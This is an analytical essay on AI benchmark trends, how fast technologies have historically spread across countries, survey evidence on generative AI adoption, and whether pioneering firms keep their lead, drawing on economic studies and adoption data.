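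Three scores are barely a trend, and whether Astra was early or late depends on whether that trend is linear or exponential. Between March and July the record rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points should have taken 4.4 months but took 1.4, so Astra was three months early. If the trend is exponential, doubling the score should have taken three weeks, so Astra was about three weeks late.

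The scale also ends at 100%. At 7.4 points a month, going from 30% to 100% takes just over nine months, so even a perfect score in July would have been less than a year ahead of the linear trend. METR has a similar problem because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, as "at least 16 hours", and it might have given much the same estimate for a model that could do a month's work.

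Test conditions can affect a score more than the model does. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its context, the information it has in view. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September. The foundation treats the lower score as the comparable one, but comparing July's 30% with September's 99.9% would make the gain look much larger.

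A fairer test for fast fields would compare a surprise with the usual size of surprises. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are more erratic. On a logarithmic scale, the typical surprise in a year was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a time horizon doubles every four months, that formula makes a fivefold surprise in one year ordinary, and only a 25-fold one, about a year and a half of progress, would stand out. Opus 4.6's lead of a month or two is far below that threshold. The threshold is only a rough guess, because the formula comes from product costs, and none of those products improved even half as fast.

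## How long have technologies taken to spread across countries?

A performance record tracks the best machine anyone has built, however many people use it, so it doesn't measure how quickly a technology spreads. That spread can be very slow. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in about 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T, according to *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006).

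Much of the research on this subject draws on the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries. Some of its records go back about two hundred years, and all of them end by 2003. In *The CHAT Dataset*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) explain that they applied a dictionary definition of technology, "a manner of accomplishing a task", as broadly as possible so that other researchers could choose the cases they needed. The list includes tractors, telegrams, hotel rooms, cheques and hernia operations.

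The list could include only technologies that someone had already counted in several countries. Health care accounts for 44 of the 104 technologies, and the data for 41 of those come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects detailed hospital statistics. Ships account for another ten, because sail, steam, motor, steam and motor combined, and all ships are each listed by number and by tonnage. Personal computers appear once. Health care and ships make up more than half of the list, and the main studies of adoption instead select between 15 and 31 major technologies.

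### Users, amounts and usage lags

One way to measure spread is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, such as the share of farmers who plant hybrid corn. This share often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. But measuring it requires deciding who counts as a potential user and surveying them, and such surveys exist for few technologies and few countries. CHAT mostly records amounts, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of telephone lines. An amount also reflects how heavily each adopter uses the technology, so it can keep growing after everyone has adopted. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that amounts don't follow the S-curve.

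Nobody can average tonnes of steel with telephone lines, so researchers convert both into years. A *usage lag* is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the example of Vietnam. In 1994 it reached the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, so its usage lag was 14 years. (Their chart actually plots computers relative to GDP, which makes a poor country look closer to the United States than a count per head would.)

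A usage lag can be negative, as it was in 2000 for the 28 of 145 countries that used mobile phones more intensively than the United States did. Lags can be measured only as far back as the American data go. Comin and colleagues give an example using income, for which their American series starts in 1820. China's income per head equalled that 1820 level in 1982, so for 1970 they could say only that China was more than 150 years behind. Statisticians call such a lag *right-censored*, meaning that only its minimum is known.

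Usage lags also combine two causes. Vietnam might have trailed because computers arrived late, or because few people bought them after they arrived. Economists separate these causes with two other measures. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *Intensity of use* is how much a country uses the technology after it arrives, relative to a leading country or group of countries.

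### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

Few countries recorded when their first tractor or telephone arrived. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, developed a way to infer the date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, the equation that they and their successors use is

y = b1 + b2 × t + b3 × ln(t − τ − D)

- y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in a country in year t.
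- τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived.
- b1 sets the overall level of use in that country.
- b2 is the steady growth that continues long after arrival.
- b3 is the strength of the early burst of growth.

For any one technology, b2 and b3 are the same in every country, while b1 and D vary. The full version also adjusts for national income.

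The lag bends the curve because it affects the growth rate in every year:

growth rate = b2 + b3 ÷ years since arrival

If a technology from 1900 has b2 = 0.02 and b3 = 1, its use in a country that got it in 1910 grows by 4% a year in 1960 and 3.7% in 1970. In a country that got it in 1950, use grows by 12% in 1960 and 7% in 1970. Fast growth that slows sharply is therefore a sign of recent arrival. A country that uses half as much in every year has a b1 lower by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, but the same growth rates. This lets researchers estimate the lag from the bend in the curve and the intensity from its height.

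This only works if the data cover the bend. Once a technology has been in use long enough, growth settles near b2 everywhere, and the arrival date can no longer be inferred from it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, kept 65% of their 1,841 country-technology pairs. Fink and colleagues kept 57% of 2,233. Both teams dropped estimates that were imprecise or that put the arrival too long before the invention. Fink's team allowed up to ten years, so a few of their estimates put the telephone's arrival eight years before its invention. Individual lags can evidently be wrong by a decade or so.

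The intensity estimates look even less stable. Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity of fertilizer use at 38% of the Western level, based on 92 countries. Fink's team put it at 95% of the level in advanced economies, based on 20 countries. Both started from CHAT and used nearly the same method.

### What the studies found

Comin and Hobijn (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones, and differences in when technologies arrived accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Comin and Mestieri found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network, which brought the total to 31 technologies, and found an average of 41 years.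 The three averages are close partly because the studies share most of their data.

The average lag of 41 years is not much use as a forecast because the lags vary widely. In Fink's results, a tenth are about 7 years or less, half are 36 or less, and a tenth are 81 or more.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles (for spinning cotton) | 1779 | 117 years |
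| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The identity of the technology alone explains 58% of the variation in lags, and the identity of the country alone explains 28%. A forecaster therefore learns more from knowing whether a new technology is more like solar power or the internet than from knowing which country will adopt it.

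Comin and Mestieri's main finding is that the gap between Western and other countries has narrowed in how soon technologies arrive but widened in how intensively they are used. On their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years. Intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983. In their simulation, the two trends together reproduce about three quarters of the widening in the income gap since 1820, with late arrival accounting for much of the effect in the nineteenth century and low intensity for much of it in the twentieth.

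Intensity is a parameter in an economic model that adjusts for income and for how strongly demand responds to price. So the overall averages, 47% in Comin and Mestieri and 53% for developing economies in Fink's study, don't mean that poorer countries have half as many machines per person.

For that, it is better to look at direct counts. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended many of CHAT's series to around 2020 and mostly measured use per person, or per hectare for farming. They compared the poorest fifth of countries with the richest fifth:

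| Technology | Period | Use in the poorest fifth as a share of use in the richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone subscriptions | 1980–2020 | 0% to 64% |
| Passenger cars | 1930–2020 | 3% to 33% |
| Fertilizer | 1960–2020 | 1.8% to 7.1% |
| Electricity consumption | 1970–2010 | 2.7% to 2.5% |
| Tractors | 1960–2010 | 4.6% to 2.5% |

Kenny and Yang conclude that countries have converged strongly in technologies that people consume, such as phones and vaccines, but more slowly and only partially in technologies used in production. The samples differ a lot. The car figures cover only 25 countries, and Kenny and Yang warn that small samples often overrepresent rich countries.

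Kenny and Yang's optimism contradicts Comin and Mestieri less than it seems to, because Kenny and Yang follow one technology over time, while Comin and Mestieri compare old technologies with new ones. The gap between countries in each technology can shrink every year even as each new technology opens a wider gap than the last. Comin and colleagues found that the gap in a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, a pace that halves it in 17 years. Convergence was about three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

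Fink's team think the divergence in intensity may have ended. Intensity in developing economies fell by 0.29% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, but rose by 1.2% for those invented after 1990. For 4G, it reached 135% of the level in advanced economies.

But the only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. In the same study, mobile phones, which CHAT measures by users, have an intensity of 43%. That figure rests on older data, and Kenny and Yang's count of subscriptions shows that poor countries have since caught up a good deal. So convergence in mobile phones is real, but Fink's results are weak evidence that it extends to new technologies in general.

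### Has the spread of technology sped up?

All of these studies find that newer technologies arrive faster. According to Fink's abstract, lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's results, in which the only technologies invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may describe a group closer to that one.

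A more serious problem is *right truncation*. The data leave out countries that haven't yet adopted a technology, which makes recent lags look short. If a technology was invented in 2000, a country that will get it in 2045 has a lag of 45 years but no curve to measure yet, so the average covers only the countries that got it quickly.

To see how large the effect could be, imagine a world in which the spread of technology never speeds up. Countries' lags are always spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, so the true average is always 40. If the data end in 2003, as CHAT's do, a researcher would find this:

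| Year of invention | Longest lag that could appear | Share of countries in the data | Average lag in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 80 years | 100% | 40 years |
| 1950 | 53 years | 66% | 27 years |
| 1973 | 30 years | 38% | 15 years |
| 1983 | 20 years | 25% | 10 years |

Lags seem to fall by three quarters although nothing has changed. The 15-year lag for 1973 is also uncomfortably close to the 14 years that the real studies report for personal computers and mobile phones.

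Fink's team describe no correction for this. Comin and Mestieri compare their estimates with seven alternatives, including one that allows for technologies becoming obsolete, but none deals with truncation. Comin and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2006. Developing countries seemed to trail the United States much less in computers and mobile phones than in cars or electricity, but they noted that this might be "merely the result of right censoring", since the measured lag for a country with almost no computers can't be longer than the American computer record.

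Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration, though. In the imaginary world, only 25% of countries would have had the internet by 2003 and 46% by 2020. In Kenny and Yang's sample of 126 countries, an average of 64% of people were online in 2020, and even in the poorest fifth of countries the average was about a quarter of that in the richest fifth. Few countries can still have lacked the internet by then.

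It is fairer to compare how far technologies spread in the same number of years. Comin and Mestieri estimate that personal computers reached 90% of the 62 countries with usable data within 17 years of their invention. That is 40% of all 139 countries in the study, even if no other country had computers by then. Electricity took 16 years to reach 10% of the 75 countries with usable data. Computers therefore spread much faster, unless the countries without usable estimates got electricity unusually early.

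Adoption lags were also falling long before computers. Comin and Hobijn found in their 2008 version that adoption accelerated throughout the two centuries of data. Rail freight, electricity and passenger aviation had average lags of 75, 49 and 28 years. Each had at least a century for long lags to appear, so truncation can't have affected these averages much.

### When the counting began

Another bias comes from the start of the data. The equation takes the logarithm of the years since arrival, which has to be a positive number, so the estimated arrival must come before a country's first figure. A lag therefore can't be longer than the time between the invention and the first figure. For several technologies, the typical estimate is at or near this limit:

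| Technology | Invention date used | Data begin | Years between | Median lag in Fink's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 1892 | 1961 | 69 | 69 |
| Fertilizer | 1910 | 1961 | 51 | 51 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 | 37 |
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |

The 3G median can exceed six years because some countries' figures start later than 2007. In half of the countries, the estimated arrival of tractors coincides with the start of the United Nations' agricultural statistics, most likely because the method couldn't identify the true date and defaulted to the earliest year available. Agencies now start counting a new technology within a few years of its launch, which they didn't do for tractors. That would shrink the estimated lags even if technologies spread no faster than before.

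The limit doesn't affect every case. Solar power's data begin 29 years after its invention date, but its median lag is 59 years because many countries' figures start much later. However, the shortest lags in the study, those for mobile networks, are among those that most closely track the start of the data.

With mobile networks, it is also unclear what counts as one technology. The study treats mobile phones, 2G, 3G and 4G as four separate cases, with average lags of 14, 8, 7 and 2 years. Countries already had phone companies, masts and customers by the time 4G appeared, so part of this decline comes from comparing a new technology with upgrades to it. Dating 4G from the first mobile phone in 1973 would add 36 years to its lag. By contrast, the study dates electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, decades before most countries had a market for them, which lengthens their lag.

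The mix of countries also changes. The data for kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery come from the OECD and cover only 16 to 24 countries. The lags of 13 to 19 years for these procedures mainly reflect how quickly medicine spread among rich countries, but they lower the average for technologies invented since 1950.

Overall, the evidence supports the view that newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did. How much sooner is much less certain, and I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure for technologies invented after 1990.

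### Technologies that never spread

Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies that had data from both rich and poor countries and from the early years of adoption. They assumed that these were a representative sample of all technologies invented in the period, and noted that they knew of no more comprehensive data. The assumption is hard to accept, because a technology could meet their inclusion rule only by spreading widely. If ten countries had tried a technology and given it up, the other 129 would have no adoption lag, and the technology would not be in the study. Kenny and Yang's similar rules require at least twenty years of data, some of it from before 1990, and some use in at least a tenth of the countries at both the start and the end of the period.

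The average of 41 years therefore describes how long technologies took to arrive in places where they did arrive and left usable records.

For AI, low intensity of use may be a more useful precedent than late arrival. If a company opens a chatbot to 150 countries on the same day, the adoption lag is close to zero in all of them. Personal computers and the internet also arrived quickly by historical standards, yet Comin and Mestieri put their average intensity of use at only 55% and 47% of the Western level.

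## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

A popular chart shows how long various inventions took to reach 100 million users. The telephone took about 75 years, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT took two months. According to one of the chart's many variants, from the AI statistics website AI Frontier, ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, compared with 730 for Twitter and 1,277 for Netflix.

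Comparing how long technologies took to reach 100 million users ignores population growth. When the telephone reached 100 million, in the early 1950s, that was about 3.7% of the 2.7 billion people alive. In January 2023, 100 million was only 1.25% of 8 billion, so the equivalent today is about 300 million users. ChatGPT still spread faster than the telephone after this correction. According to AI Frontier, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so ChatGPT passed 300 million within 39 months of its launch.

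The chart also compares the number of telephones with the number of people. Households and offices shared telephones, so the telephone had 100 million users well before there were 100 million telephones. Each telephone needed a wire to the building, which somebody had to pay for, whereas a new ChatGPT user could open a free account on a device she already owned, over a network that other companies had spent decades building.

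Finally, comparing ChatGPT with the telephone means comparing one product with a whole technology. ChatGPT's record as the fastest product to reach 100 million users lasted about six months, until Meta's Threads, a rival to Twitter, did it in five days in July 2023. Threads grew that fast because anyone with an Instagram account could join almost instantly, and its speed is no reason to think it will matter more than the telephone.

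### When does the clock start?

Studies of adoption across countries count from a technology's invention, while the chart counts from ChatGPT's launch. The starting date matters a great deal for AI because researchers worked on it for decades before they had much to sell.

By August 2024, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compares this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest point researchers could measure. Those counts start when each technology went on sale to a mass market. The table adds earlier starting dates, using Fink and colleagues' invention dates for the computer and the internet.

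| Technology | Clock starts with | Years to the measurement | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | Nearly 40% |
| Generative AI | The transformer, 2017 | 7 | Nearly 40% |
| Generative AI | The workshop that launched AI as a field, 1956 | 68 | Nearly 40% |
| Internet | Mass-market launch, 1995 | 2 | 20% |
| Internet | Invention, 1983 | 14 | 20% |
| Personal computer | Mass-market launch, 1981 | 3 | 20% |
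| Personal computer | Invention, 1973 | 11 | 20% |

Today's chatbots are built on the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, so that is probably the fairest invention date for them. Counting from 1956 is a bit like dating the personal computer from the room-sized machines of the 1940s, and it makes AI's spread look extremely slow. With either of the more reasonable dates, generative AI reached twice the share of adults in the same time or less.

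### The comparison with computers and the internet

The American figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). In August 2024 they ran the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at work and at home, and they have repeated it every quarter. They ask adults aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside work. They compare the answers with older surveys on computers and the internet, taken a similar number of years after each technology's launch.

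Comparing technologies at the same age avoids right truncation, which makes recent adoption lags look short. The comparison also uses a sample of the whole adult population instead of one company's count of accounts.

The result for work was less clear than the overall result. In their working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer, with 23% of workers using it in the previous week. In the published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the weekly figure is 27% and work adoption is faster than the computer's. In both versions, overall adoption was faster than for either older technology.

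The Decoder points out that computers and the internet were more expensive than AI and needed more infrastructure, which makes direct comparison difficult. More people did use AI sooner, but that doesn't show they wanted it more, because trying a chatbot costs much less than trying a computer did. Someone who paid a month's wages for a computer in 1983 presumably already planned to use it.

The evidence supports the claim that AI has spread faster in America than the computer and the internet did. But two technologies are a very small sample, and both are famous successes. A survey of every consumer technology since 1980 might include some that spread faster than AI.

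The share of American adults who use generative AI outside work rose from 45.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use for work or personal purposes at 62% in May 2026. For use at work, it reports that Gallup and Bick's team find a continuing rise towards 50%, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues finds a decrease.

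### Why firms seemed to adopt AI overnight

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. Then the bureau began asking about use "in any business function", which also covers work like marketing and accounts, and the share was 17.3%.

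Joining the two series gives a rise in adoption of 7.3 percentage points, or 73%, in two months. The old series had been rising by only about 0.27 points a month, which would add about half a point in that time. If that pace held, nearly seven of the 7.3 points came from the new wording.

AI use has grown modestly under the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. Use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but hardly changed among smaller ones.

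Firms predicted their own AI adoption quite well in 2025. At the start of the year, around 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate in June was in line with that. Over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the Census Bureau's figure had not risen above 20% by early May. This record is short, but so far firms have not adopted AI faster than they planned.

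The answer depends greatly on the unit of analysis. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, uses the same Census survey and found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised this to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. TechInformed reports that the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

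The 32% and the 78% are estimates of nearly the same thing, so firm size can't explain the gap between them. The Federal Reserve suggests explanations including question wording, how much use respondents think is worth mentioning, and a wish to impress. The Census Bureau also asks only about the previous two weeks. A gap this large is a good reason to compare each survey only with its own earlier rounds.

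### Microsoft's figures for countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous report. The share was 18.8% by the second quarter, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). If it kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would reach half in about 2034.

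| Second quarter of 2026 | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Germany | 32.3% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |

The country figures are from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. Microsoft calculates them from anonymous data from its own products, not from a survey, and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, a person who visits any of 19 AI tools once counts the same as someone who uses one every day.

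Microsoft's method seems to miss many people. It finds that 33% of working-age Americans use generative AI for any purpose, while Bick's team finds nearly 55% even when counting only use outside work. One possible reason is that Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers and only partly capture Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. The data for China, Russia and Iran are even weaker.

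Microsoft plans to count more AI services in its next report and expects the change to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. This could create a break in the series like the one in the Census Bureau's.

The Global South's rate of AI use was 56% of the Global North's in both of the first two quarters of 2026, so the relative gap hardly changed. Headlines about the report emphasise a growing divide between rich and poor countries, and the gap did widen in absolute terms, from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap is unusually small for a technology less than four years after its launch, though the rates count any use at all, not how much people in each place use AI.

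Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) gives a much higher world figure, citing Stanford's AI Index as saying that generative AI has reached about 53% of the world's population. The same article ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28.3%. If only 23 countries are above 28.3%, and even the United Arab Emirates is at 64%, the world can't average 53% on that measure. The 53% probably describes a smaller group of people or comes from a different kind of survey.

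WIPO's 2026 study would be a natural place to look for a comparison over two centuries, but the newest technology it measures is 4G.

### From trying AI to changing how people work

The share of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work they do with it. These American figures come from different dates, but they show how quickly the numbers shrink as the test gets harder:

| What counts | Date | Result |
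|---|---|---|
| Using generative AI outside work | Second quarter of 2026 | 54.8% of adults |
| Using it for work | November 2025 | About 41% of workers |
| Using it every workday | Late 2024 | 10% of workers |
| Working hours in which people use it | Late 2024 | 1% to 7% of all hours |
| Working hours saved | First quarter of 2026 | 2.2% of all hours |

The last row is from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Bick's team asks people who used AI at work in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the savings are about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, up a third from 39 minutes a year earlier.

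Self-reported time savings could easily be wrong. People may forget the time they spent checking a chatbot's answers, or guess badly at how long a task would have taken without it. And an hour saved adds nothing to production if the worker spends it on something else. Still, the team asks the same question each quarter, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the figure for any one quarter.

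The same economists, with Tyler Schumacher, have also studied AI use by occupation and task. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. Use is much less common on individual tasks. For fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. The economists describe adoption as widespread but "shallow".

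Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) reports Microsoft's caution that a high share of users doesn't prove that AI is raising productivity or growth. It also describes the company's survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI. The effects these workers perceived were more than twice as strongly associated with organisational factors, such as culture and support from managers, as with their own attitudes and behaviour. The survey measured perceptions, not output, but it fits the idea that companies have to reorganise before they get much out of AI.

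### Will AI change work slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide the process into inventing AI methods, building useful products, early use of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations change how they work. Better models can speed up the first stages, but diffusion depends on how fast people, firms and laws adapt. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They don't see occasional chatbot use as strong evidence of fast diffusion, because it can spread widely without affecting many hours of work.

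Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Electricity is a memorable precedent, but the wider record is consistent with it. Poor countries have caught up more in consumer technologies than in those used in production, and computers and the internet arrived in most countries long before people there used them as intensively as in the West.

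People who expect faster change reply that AI is unusually easy to adopt. It runs on devices people already have, and AI companies buy most of the expensive equipment. Some historical evidence supports this. Fink and colleagues contrast hybrid corn with a dozen innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways that the economist Edwin Mansfield studied in 1961, most of which required buyers to invest heavily in new equipment. 4G, which built on existing phone networks, also spread quickly. But the cost of equipment is only one obstacle. A hospital that can get AI for free still has to decide who checks the AI's answers and who is liable when they are wrong.

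Another argument is that AI can help with its own adoption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become like a remote worker whom a company could hire. Such a system could learn a firm's procedures by reading its documents and messages, so the firm would have less need to reorganise around it. None of the technologies in the historical surveys could do this, so their adoption lags aren't evidence for or against the argument. Exame reports that, according to the AI Index, most business functions still had single-digit use of *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

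Today's shallow use doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would have predicted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, and Aschenbrenner expected firms to get limited value from AI until it could work like an employee. What happens next should be more informative, though a slowdown in the number of users would not be. The S-shaped curve that adoption often follows has this formula:

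share of users in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Here K is the final share, b sets the speed, and a sets the timing. Growth is fastest when the share reaches half of K. Since K can't exceed 100%, a technology on this curve starts to slow by the time half of people use it. Personal use of AI in America has already passed that point, so it would soon slow even if everyone eventually adopted it.

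The hours saved at work have much more room to grow. They will reach 4.3% of working hours in early 2030 if they keep rising by about half a percentage point a year, or 6.8% if they keep growing by a third each year. A figure near 4.3% would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, while one well above 6.8% would be hard to reconcile with diffusion over decades. It would also help to know whether small firms catch up, whether most people start using AI for more than a few tasks, and whether firms that use AI produce more per worker than similar firms that don't.

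Surveys of workers miss jobs that companies have given entirely to AI systems, because no employee is left to report the hours saved. The fastest kind of adoption would therefore barely show up in Bick's figures, and researchers would have to look for it in what firms produce and how many people they employ.

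## How long do firms keep a technological lead?

A technology can spread quickly while the firm that first sold it falls behind. Remington Rand opened the market for mainframe computers in 1951 with a sale to the US Census Bureau. IBM made its first sale two years later and dominated the market by 1955. To judge whether the company that gets ahead in AI is likely to stay ahead, we need records that include early leaders that lost their lead, as Remington Rand did.

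A *technological lead* is the time by which one firm is ahead of the next on a stated measure. This is different from how long the firm stays ahead, since a firm could be two months ahead of its rivals for ten years. Both depend on the measure:

| Measure | The lead begins when a firm | The lead ends when |
|---|---|---|
| First to market | Makes the first sale | A rival starts selling a similar product |
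| Market share | Sells more than anyone else | Another firm sells more |
| Best product | Has the top score on some test | Another firm scores higher |
| Profit | Earns more than is normal | Its profits fall back to normal |

### Pioneers that surveys missed

Until the early 1990s, most research suggested that the first firm in a market kept a large advantage. Much of it used PIMS, a database in which someone at each business reported whether it had been a pioneer, an early follower or a late entrant. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets.

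The survey left out pioneers that had already failed. Successful businesses also seem to have been more likely to remember themselves as first. Of the businesses surveyed, 52% called themselves pioneers, including some that competed directly with each other. The survey encouraged this by asking only whether a business was "one of the pioneers".

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for the real pioneers in books and magazines, preferring accounts written when each market was new. Such accounts can be surprising. A restaurant chain that *Financial World* praised in 1965 as the "most fabulous success story" in its business was Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's. They covered 50 product categories and found enough information on 36 of them to calculate these rates:

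| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Lead the market today | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

"Today" means about 1990. A pioneer counted as a failure if its original brand was no longer on sale in the category, which was true of 17 of the 36. The other 19 had an average market share of 19%. Counting the failures as zero lowers the average to 10%, so leaving out failed pioneers accounts for about half of the gap between 10% and 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to surveys that misidentified the pioneer.

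The early leaders in the last column had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and their 28% share is close to what the surveys reported for "pioneers". For example, 3M was selling copiers nine years before Xerox, and about 30 companies made them by the time Xerox entered, but many people think of Xerox as the first.

Golder and Tellis identified early leaders by their success, so the table's early-leader column leaves out firms that entered late and failed. The table therefore doesn't show that entering later is safer. A fair comparison would need the failure rate of all later entrants, which Golder and Tellis don't give.

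The 36 categories were drawn in three batches, and the differences between them show that a sample of famous pioneers makes pioneering look more successful. The first batch had 17 fairly recent consumer products, and 53% of the pioneers had failed. The last had seven categories with famous pioneers, such as instant photography, and only 29% had failed. The famous pioneers had an average market share of 21%, compared with 6% in the first batch. Even in the famous group, some of the supposed pioneers, including Xerox and Polaroid, had not been first.

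### What the failure rate leaves out

If the 36 categories were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 32% and 63%. They weren't random, and most of the known biases make pioneers look more successful than they were. Every category became an established market, so firms that pioneered a product nobody wanted are missing. Golder and Tellis may also have overlooked some earlier entrants that failed and left no record.

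Other choices make the record look worse for pioneers. The oldest pioneers, the makers of daguerreotype cameras, started in 1839, and few firms of any kind survive for 150 years. A critic named Rooney told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the 47% failure rate was too high because many start-ups go out of business by selling at a profit. This is a good objection to treating "failure" as a financial loss. Golder and Tellis didn't measure profit, and they accept that some pioneers may have met their profit goals before they disappeared.

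Which firm counts as the pioneer also depends on how broadly researchers define the category. Light beer counts as its own category, with a pioneer that appeared 14 years before Miller Lite. If researchers define categories narrowly enough, they can call almost any successful firm the pioneer of something, so Golder and Tellis used broad categories where they could.

Pioneers in the 16 categories that began after the Second World War led their markets for a median of five years. The mean was 12 years because a few led for much longer. Those first years were often worth little, since hardly anyone was buying the product yet.

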